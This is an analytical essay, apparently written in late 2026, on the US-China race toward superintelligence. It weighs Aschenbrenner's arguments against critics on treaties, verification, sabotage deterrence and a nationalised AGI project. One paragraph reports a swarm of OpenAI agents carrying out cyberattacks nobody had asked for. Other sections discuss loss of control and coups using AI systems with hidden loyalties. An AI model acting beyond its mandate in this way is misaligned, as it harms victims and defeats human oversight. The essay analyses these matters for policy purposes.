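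Xi has spoken of AI with growing urgency and growing worry. In January 2026 he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and ranked it with quantum computing and biotechnology, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech*. By July he was warning of an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", as Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy cited by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

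By then, two of the events that Aschenbrenner expected to make Beijing take AGI seriously had happened: early automation of software engineering and an explosion in AI revenue. The party was at least discussing the intelligence explosion, but its journal Qiushi presented it as a danger to humanity. Aschenbrenner had expected Beijing to see it mainly as a way to win.

### Military use

The Chinese military wants AI, but an army can want better drones and faster planning without believing that superintelligence would let one side disarm the other. The Chinese government wrote in a 2019 white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military over two years. Reuters reported the same year that the state arms maker Norinco had shown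 a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon also buys AI from OpenAI, Google and others for similar purposes.

There is little public evidence that China's leaders hold that belief. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though China's short account adds little detail. Speeches and communiqués would not reveal a secret programme, but satellite images would probably show a very large cluster.

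### How far behind China is

When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 more than a year after its release. The gap is now much smaller. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the best American ones are not. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests.

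| Model | Country | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December the lag was 93 days, or about three months. Using a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. An Alibaba manager quoted by the South China Morning Post in June put the gap at 100 days.

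These figures probably make the Chinese models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions and train for them. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. This matters most for an intelligence explosion, which would probably begin with unreleased models.

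Aschenbrenner thought American algorithms could soon be two to four years ahead, and even a ten-month lead is far short of that. He would blame poor security for the smaller lead, and training on the answers of American models does explain some of it. But Chan points out that Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations, which American AI leaders recognise, and have become very good at getting results from few chips.

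### Chips

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest clusters, and thought China would have the advantage there. So far chips have held Chinese companies back more than electricity has. The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with weaker versions that met the rules. The US banned sales of those too in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of them in 2024. The US later relaxed the rules for the H200 but kept its ban on the newer Blackwell chips.

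Chinese companies got around the ban partly by renting chips in other countries. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of buying servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres.

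The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. It also reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. Better American defences against copying had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

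Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of how this would affect the gap. A model that starts 64 days behind would be about eight months behind just before its successor appears if the successor takes six months, and about 14 months behind if it takes a year. Other Chinese laboratories would release models in between, so the national gap should grow less than Moonshot's. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the national gap at up to nine months.

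The shortage also weakens an argument that ChinaTalk's sceptic made in early 2025. China had added over a million AI chips in 2024, but in small, often underused clusters, and the sceptic concluded that investors' lack of belief in AGI was a bigger problem than a lack of chips. By late 2026, at least the leading laboratories wanted more good chips than they could get.

### The hawks and the sceptics

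The hawkish reading, that China is racing to build AGI, could be true without a secret Manhattan Project. In the Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 paper *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the analyst Johnson argues that Beijing has combined AGI and practical uses of AI in "a single, state-directed project of geoeconomic power" rather than choosing between them. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, by William Hannas and colleagues, argues that China's companies, institutes and national government all share the goal of AGI, and that larger language models may not be the best way to reach it. On this view, a more general system could learn from the experience supplied by AI in robots and factories, which would make AI Plus part of the race.

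Chan, the clearest of the sceptics, thinks Chinese developers are racing for efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing's policies steer them that way. In a February 2026 newsletter, *Does China care about AGI?*, he finds it puzzling that Beijing and Washington agree that AI is important, yet only Washington seems to care about a race to AGI.

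If the hawks count every AI-equipped factory as a step towards AGI, almost nothing Beijing does could count against their view. Chan's evidence is ambiguous, because a laboratory that badly wanted AGI but had few chips would also work hard on efficiency. After the release of Kimi K3, an article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's interest in adoption meant China had no interest in the frontier.

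The most useful evidence is therefore what Beijing does when the two aims conflict. One sign of a race would be gathering its scattered chips into one or two very large clusters, which ChinaTalk said in 2025 would change its view. Another would be letting the best laboratories import all the chips they want, at the expense of Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's limits on the H200 support Chan's view, while its stake in DeepSeek gives some support to Johnson's. On balance, the public record shows companies that want AGI and a government that increasingly supports them, but not the all-out effort Aschenbrenner predicted.

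Secrecy would be another sign of a race, because a government that saw its companies' models as the beginnings of a decisive weapon would not let them give the weights away. In the summer of 2026, media reports suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open models, though DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among specialists, found it unclear whether the motive was safety or competition. In November, Moonshot still released the weights of its best model for anyone to download.

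## A secure lead first or an agreement first

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, although he cannot show that one exists. A little over an hour into the interview, Patel asks why not start with an offer to cooperate, since all of humanity is developing superintelligence and humanity's distant descendants will hardly remember either country. Aschenbrenner replies that cooperation would be ideal, but that neither side could rely on a treaty when it mattered most.

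### Why he expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner first argues that the great powers were able to cut their nuclear arsenals from about 60,000 warheads to 10,000 because neither side could gain much by cheating. If one side secretly went back up to 20,000, the other could still destroy that country. If a rogue state built its first bomb, the great powers would still have thousands more. An agreement to keep no warheads would be less stable, because the first country to break it would have the only bomb in the world. Aschenbrenner dates the cuts to the 1980s, although most came after 1990.

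Rapid technical change can make even a partial agreement unstable. Aschenbrenner says that in the 1930s the other European states had disarmed and had hardly any modern aircraft, so a German crash programme could quickly upset the balance of air power.

He thinks AI will combine both problems. A country on the verge of an intelligence explosion could go from AGI to a decisive weapon within months, and its rival would know this. He imagines each government reasoning, "If we can get three months ahead, we win." In *Situational Awareness* he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" and says governments have struggled even with climate treaties, which he considers a far easier problem.

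This argument holds only if a lead of a few months is decisive, which is doubtful unless progress is much more than ten times as fast as now. It also depends on the cheating country finishing before anyone can stop it. Patel had argued about this with the historian Richard Rhodes, who favours complete nuclear disarmament. Rhodes thought a country building a bomb in a disarmed world would need about six months, long enough for the others to agree to invade. Patel had not believed him, but he suggests AI might be easier to police. Large data centres are visible from space, draw enormous amounts of power and cannot move, and a cruise missile could destroy one.

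Arms-control specialists call the time a cheat needs its "breakout time", and treaties can lengthen it. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that making enough material for a bomb would take about a year instead of two or three months. If an AI treaty only required both sides to slow down, either could break it in days by moving chips from customer service to research. If it also limited the number of chips, a cheat would first have to obtain more and build somewhere to run them. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong against a promise to slow down but much weaker against a limit on chips.

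### The lead as a margin of safety

Aschenbrenner would wait to negotiate until the American and Chinese governments could both see that the democratic coalition was going to win. His deal would include shared benefits, a promise of non-interference, and a fixed ratio of computing power for China. AI systems on both sides would help to enforce the ratio. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

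The lead would also give researchers time to deal with the new technical problems of controlling AI that Aschenbrenner expects during the intelligence explosion. They might need to stop for six months, or to move much of their computing power from improving the system to checking that it does what people intend. In the essay, he calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would fall four months behind, which is why he expects it to keep racing.

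By this standard, the American lead in late 2026 is too short. Estimates range from about three to ten months, so a six-month stop would use up most or all of it.

Theft could shorten the lead further. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the race is always potentially close if China can steal the weights, and that there is no point in improving the software faster while it can. He sees little evidence for Aschenbrenner's suggestion that China might be the more reckless of the two. If cooperation proves impossible, he thinks American unwillingness is the more likely reason.

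A lead in AGI makes people safer only if the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of it. Late in 1944, American investigators in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had begun out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. A government that believed a few months could determine the course of the century would be under similar pressure to keep going.

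### Strikes on data centres and Taiwan

Aschenbrenner expects a close race to include a dangerous period after one side has a superintelligence on its cluster but before it has built the robots and weapons to defend itself. The other side would have "an enormous incentive for first strike", since destroying one data centre might prevent a permanent defeat. It could use missiles or untraceable sabotage. The model for such sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Aschenbrenner wants the United States to prepare something similar to use against a Chinese project.

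Aschenbrenner thinks the only way to protect the AI clusters early on is to threaten nuclear retaliation. Eisenhower and Kennedy made the same threat over West Berlin, which their troops could not have held. He calls this a terrible option and finds it somewhat insane that it worked in Berlin.

Taiwan adds to the danger because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Aschenbrenner says people who study the island's defence speak of the "terrible twenties", because American naval strength will be at a low point late in the decade, when China wants its forces to be ready. He asks listeners to imagine the Cold War with all the world's uranium in Berlin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise concludes that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war. China would also lose chips in such a war, since its companies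 rely on American designs made in Taiwanese factories.

Patel asks why China would not invade Taiwan or blow up a data centre in Arizona if an American superintelligence is its worst outcome and the United States is on course to build one. Aschenbrenner repeats that the United States would probably have to threaten nuclear retaliation, agrees that an invasion would look appealing, and says "God help us all." He does not explain why a clear American lead would make an attack less likely. His plan expects China to negotiate because it knows it will lose, but knowing this also gives China its best reason to attack while it still can.

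The promised deal may not prevent this. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a state sometimes attacks a rising rival because the rival cannot credibly promise to hold back once it is stronger. An America with superintelligence could break its promise not to interfere at no risk to itself. When Patel doubts that such a promise would be credible, Aschenbrenner says that AI systems would help to enforce it, and Patel sets the matter aside.

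The history of nuclear weapons also gives little reason to expect that a lead will produce an agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which it would give up its weapons once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting them. Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead in 1946 was too small, because a few bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union.

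### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use these dangers to argue against racing at all. They accept two premises from Aschenbrenner's side: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that anyone who believes both premises should want to avoid the race.

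If the premises are true, each government must see the other's project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack, by hackers or with conventional weapons, could look less risky than letting the project finish. In one war game they cite, the countries that were falling behind regularly went to war with the leader. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to escape this:

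- China might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret, but it would be too large to hide.
- China might expect to win, but then the race is close and nobody has a margin for safety.

The United States has no lead if Chinese spies can get into the laboratories, but keeping them out gives China more reason to use force. The security measures that Aschenbrenner wants could therefore make an attack more likely, and concentrating the whole effort at a few guarded sites would make it easier to hit.

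The second part of the argument is that pursuing a decisive lead risks losing control of the AI. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see a lead coming and catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such a jump, because researchers would have almost no time to adapt them to a far more capable system. A race would make this worse by drawing people and chips away from safety research. Katzke and Futerman also think that a weapon this decisive would give the few people controlling it too much power for American democracy to survive.

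They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate this with invented payoffs. The payoffs given here follow the text's description, because the printed table swaps the 2 and the 0.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| US races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

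Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these payoffs, even a fairly unreliable system of inspection would be enough to make holding back the better choice.

Aschenbrenner would reject these payoffs because he thinks a country racing alone could win everything, so its payoff should be the highest in the table. If it were 15 instead of 2, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. But a country that races could also lose control of the superintelligence it builds. If success is worth 15 and losing control is worth nothing, a country should prefer mutual restraint once it puts the chance of losing control above one in three. The disagreement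 over treaties therefore depends largely on how hard each side thinks superintelligence is to control.

In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it does not build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse that decision, even though China might still cheat. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

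### If nobody can control the winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, puts the chance of losing control much higher. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he criticizes what he calls the "entente delusion", the belief that a coalition of democracies can safely win the race. He argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it, and both countries will suffer. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

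If Tegmark is right that nobody can control superintelligence, a country gains nothing from breakout, and each government has a selfish reason to forbid such systems at home whatever the other does. He suggests that each adopt its own safety standards, as governments do for medicines, and develop "tool AI" that people can control. He expects the two countries to then press everyone else to do the same. This plan depends on both governments sharing his pessimism. If one of them believes it can control superintelligence, it will race, and the other's restraint won't protect anyone.

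Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, agrees with more of Aschenbrenner's argument. In his *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he accepts that superintelligence may be 5 or 15 years away, that mistakes could kill everyone and that the laboratories need far better security. But he rejects the assumption that researchers can learn to control superintelligence in that time. He compares a superintelligence built on this schedule to a doomsday device, as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else.

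He wants the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit such systems until people understand them much better. As a first step, governments could confine advanced AI development to a small number of clusters and monitor them all under the same rules for every country. They could then stop the work if they later decided to. Aschenbrenner's plan would not give them that option during the most dangerous years, because it has no shared controls until one side has won.

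Aschenbrenner does not think the problem is easy, but he expects researchers to "muddle through" by first controlling systems slightly more capable than people and then using those systems to help with the next ones. Mowshowitz calls him dangerously optimistic about this, and says the mistake is serious enough that some of Aschenbrenner's recommendations might backfire. A longer lead is valuable if a year or two of work would probably solve the problem, but no plausible lead is long enough if it would take decades.

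### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that states can hold back from racing to superintelligence without having to trust each other. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they warn that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke China to respond. They assume that a rival's bid threatens a state whether the rival becomes dominant or loses control of its AI. They add that an AI project is easy to sabotage, since an attacker can bribe its staff, hack its computers, cut its power or bomb its buildings. They conclude that each state can stop the other's bid, and that if both know this, neither will make one.

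They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the situation. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments agree on which responses are more serious than others, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. In their view, the vulnerability that frightens Aschenbrenner keeps the peace.

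Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND dispute the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires a state to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. That strike might also fail, because developers can spread their work over many sites.

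David Abecassis, of Bensinger's institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires a line that both sides can recognise early enough to act. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw it where AI begins to improve itself without people. Abecassis thinks this is too late and too hard to observe, and wants an earlier line.

Events have strengthened his objection. If self-improvement begins with the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, it begins gradually and inside a company's offices. China could not have used satellites to identify the moment to strike, and even METR, with access to internal data, could measure the change only roughly.

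### How to check an agreement

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many treaties fail because a state that lets a rival inspect enough to confirm compliance also reveals secrets the rival could use against it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that arms control is easiest when the military form of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions before anyone has built it, because building it would need huge, distinctive data centres.

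That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. The models that speed up research at Anthropic are closely related to the ones it sells and run on the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if better algorithms made training runs much smaller. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the rate Epoch AI gives for a 10 GW cluster, a site of about 20 MW, one-fiftieth the size of the largest in 2026, could complete that many in 100 days. A cheat might therefore not need a 100 GW data centre, which Patel rightly says nobody can hide.

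Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips are doing. Under a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the record and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the record was accurate. They could do this without taking the model away. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify an agreement with these methods, but that engineers had yet to build or test much of the equipment.

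A limit on all the computing power a company uses for AI research might be easier to check than a limit on single training runs, because the experiments behind a model take far more chips than the final run. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys verification methods that one country could use alone and methods that need the other's consent. A verified slowdown would need some methods that require consent, so talks would have to start well before the two countries signed an agreement.

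### The choice in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare for verification. This would make a slowdown possible at short notice without committing either country to one.

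Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

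Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. But a year is longer than the highest estimate of the American lead, so the United States could not take that much time alone without letting China catch up. The plan therefore depends on the third step, which is also the hardest.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) went into more detail about American law. He called for risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and government power over the pace of development. Under his proposal, nobody could use a much more capable model to improve the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful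 AI first, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had also argued that democracies must lead and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Amodei thus largely agrees with Aschenbrenner on who should lead, but he would start slowing down and talking to China before the lead is secure.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reverses Aschenbrenner's order. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

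Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would buy. The project's model gives these median delays, all of them very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

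The figure in the first row rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland also considers delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, which would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The United States could probably take all of these steps without losing its present lead, but the combined delay would be far shorter than Amodei's year or two.

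Lifland's plan also has a timing problem. The first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic weapons lasted two and a half years, and if only the United States paused, it would lose its lead long before talks of that length ended. Negotiators would have to work much faster, or China would have to join the pause early.

Other critics think Amodei goes too far, or is the wrong person to decide. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with those who want to win the race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is ahead and about to sell shares. The public seems to favour going slower. In an AP-NORC poll from early October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

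China may also reject the deal that a country seeking a lead first would offer. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner would offer. Salib would still have Washington pressure Beijing by threatening "throttling", but the aim would be an agreement that binds both countries.

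The US and Chinese governments have started to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at a meeting planned for September. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to discuss loss of control and the pace of development, though it expected no treaty. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, and that it would meet by November. The countries also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how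 the two presidents' November agreement on military decisions will work.

None of these steps limits anyone's chips, training runs or research. They could still reduce the risk of a strike launched in panic or by mistake, which is serious in every version of the race. Washington and Moscow also began with communications, setting up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

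## A government AGI project

A pause, a treaty or a deliberate race would each need someone with authority over the American laboratories. Aschenbrenner expects the national security agencies to take that authority, and much of his dispute with Patel is about whether they should. The claim that they should needs different evidence from the prediction that they will, because they could take control and the result could still be a disaster. Aschenbrenner writes that perhaps the most important open question is whether the government project will be competent.

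Aschenbrenner bases the prediction on precedents. In *Situational Awareness* he recalls that Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the country recognizing the threat of COVID. The Manhattan Project started more slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but Fermi received only $6,000 for his experiments, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months in 1941. The full effort began that December. Aschenbrenner expects the government's response to AI to be just as late and clumsy at first, and then enormous. The trigger might be an AI hacking critical systems or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site once the project begins.

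Patel supports Aschenbrenner's view with an anecdote. On a visit to Washington, Patel asked people in AI policy how likely nationalisation was, and they said it was rare and legally difficult. When he asked whether those obstacles would hold for superintelligence, they guessed that the government would nationalise it. Aschenbrenner calls this the short summary of his essay.

### The forms it could take

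"Government project" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in who gives the orders. The two men mention at least five.

| Form | How it would work | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation | The researchers work directly for the government | The Manhattan Project |
| Joint venture | Laboratories and cloud companies merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, under government direction | The voluntary promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 |
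| Defence contracting | A private company builds the system to the government's order | Boeing, Lockheed Martin |
| Compulsion | The government uses the Defense Production Act to claim the companies' computing power | None |
| Public-private partnership | The government pays in advance and companies do the work | Operation Warp Speed, the COVID vaccine programme |

Aschenbrenner leans towards a joint venture or a contract, and tells Patel that the project will look most like Operation Warp Speed. He notes that even this would give private companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the law bars them from possessing a finished one.

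The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the act might be enough to bring AGI development under direct government control, but the courts might disagree. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills, even though he said the army needed the steel.

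The government could also buy a laboratory against its owners' will. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Constitution lets the government take any property, including shares, if it pays just compensation. Anthropic hoped to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year, but Porcaro thinks the government might get control for much less.

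### Guarding the work and commanding it

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is nearly enough reason for a government AGI project, because no company can withstand a determined effort by a foreign state. He tells Patel that he would want a national project even if China were not a competitor, because Russia, Iran and North Korea would steal the technology too, and even a small cluster might be enough to design biological weapons. He concedes that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when the United States had no serious rival, the government could have been less involved.

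Patel doubts that a government project would be secure either. Aschenbrenner replies that only the government has ever done this kind of work. The government's record is mixed. In 2015 officials disclosed that hackers, whom they linked to China, had copied files on 21.5 million people, including background checks for security clearances. A year later an unknown group began publishing hacking tools built by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic spying service. Nobody has stolen an American nuclear weapon, but files are much easier to steal.

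A national project would also depend on a vulnerable supply chain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that data centres built from existing parts could contain components that China had already sabotaged. Making those parts in the United States would take years, too long for a crash programme starting in 2027.

Even if the government is better at security, it does not have to run the research. It could vet staff and protect buildings at several competing companies, as it already does for defence contractors. Aschenbrenner partly accepts this when he says that intelligence agencies would run security "at the very least". He needs his other argument, about who should hold the power, to justify a government project rather than government security at private companies.

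### Chief executives and presidents

Aschenbrenner says only two or three companies will be able to afford the clusters, so open-source software will not spread the power widely. He argues that if one company is six months ahead, leaving the work in private hands means betting that its chief executive will be a benevolent dictator. If two or three are equally advanced, none will want to let another win, and they will race through the period when mistakes are most dangerous.

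Patel compares such a company to a fertiliser factory. Its owner could have blown up ancient Rome, but nobody today depends on the goodwill of fertiliser makers, because markets and other private interests keep them in check. Aschenbrenner answers that a company with superintelligence, unlike a fertiliser maker, could probably overthrow the US government. He argues that Americans keep nuclear weapons safe by having one government hold them all, restrained by laws and courts, rather than giving every state its own arsenal. He calls this a great achievement of civilisation and traces it back to the Landfrieden of the Holy Roman Empire, under which towns took their quarrels to an imperial court instead of fighting.

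Patel then argues that if superintelligence would let a company stage a coup, it would let a president stage one too. Speaking in June 2024, he names Donald Trump as the most likely president in 2025 and says he would be very concerned to see Trump with that capability. He would also worry about a company with a year's lead, but if progress were slower, he would prefer the companies. He does not think the government is obviously the better choice in any combination of these cases.

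Aschenbrenner relies on the 200-year record of American institutions and compares it with that of the AI laboratories. The laboratories' special arrangements failed their first test in November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within five days. A government project would have more checks on it. Congress would approve the funding, and he thinks the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. The Manhattan Project had no such oversight, and even the vice president did not know about it. Allies would also have a say, as they did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use atomic weapons without each other's consent.

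Patel finds the track record less reassuring. He says American institutions have nearly broken several times and most other countries have suffered a revolution or a ruinous war, and he considers dictatorship the normal condition of mankind. He adds that even a strong army has trouble ruling people with rifles, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Aschenbrenner says the government "could just nuke the whole country".

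This reply leaves out why coups have been difficult. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and bombing them doesn't achieve that. In a footnote to his essay, Aschenbrenner says that a chief executive could stage a coup without any help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with the same systems could do without soldiers and officials. The 200-year record comes from a period when taking over the United States required the cooperation of many thousands of people, and superintelligence would remove that requirement for governments as well as companies.

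Aschenbrenner's best answer is for developers to train the AI systems themselves to follow the Constitution, just as officers must refuse unlawful orders. This safeguard would depend on who writes the systems' instructions and who can inspect the trained systems.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems that are openly loyal to them, for example in the armed forces. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that other people then adopt. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack. The paper applies all three to heads of state as well as company executives. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to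 the strongest models. Shared access would be the hardest of these to arrange under a single project, because one organisation would hold every leading model.

### The price of centralisation

Patel objects that top-down control defeats the purpose of beating China, and his concern is partly about power and partly about who benefits. He wants companies to improve their security under regulation, stay private and sell AGI to everyone, so that McDonald's, JP Morgan and a random start-up all get better at what they do, as businesses did in the Industrial Revolution. Aschenbrenner also expects broad use, but later. He cites Boeing, which developed bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

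Patel asks what the rest of society could offer a project that already had robot factories, fusion reactors and decades of secret science. Boeing needed customers after the war, but such a project would need nothing from anyone outside it. Aschenbrenner says, "I don't know. That'll be rough," and treats distribution as a separate problem. He never answers the objection, but it also applies to a private company that gets far enough ahead. Patel avoids it only by assuming that companies sell each new system as they develop it, so that everyone else grows richer at the same time.

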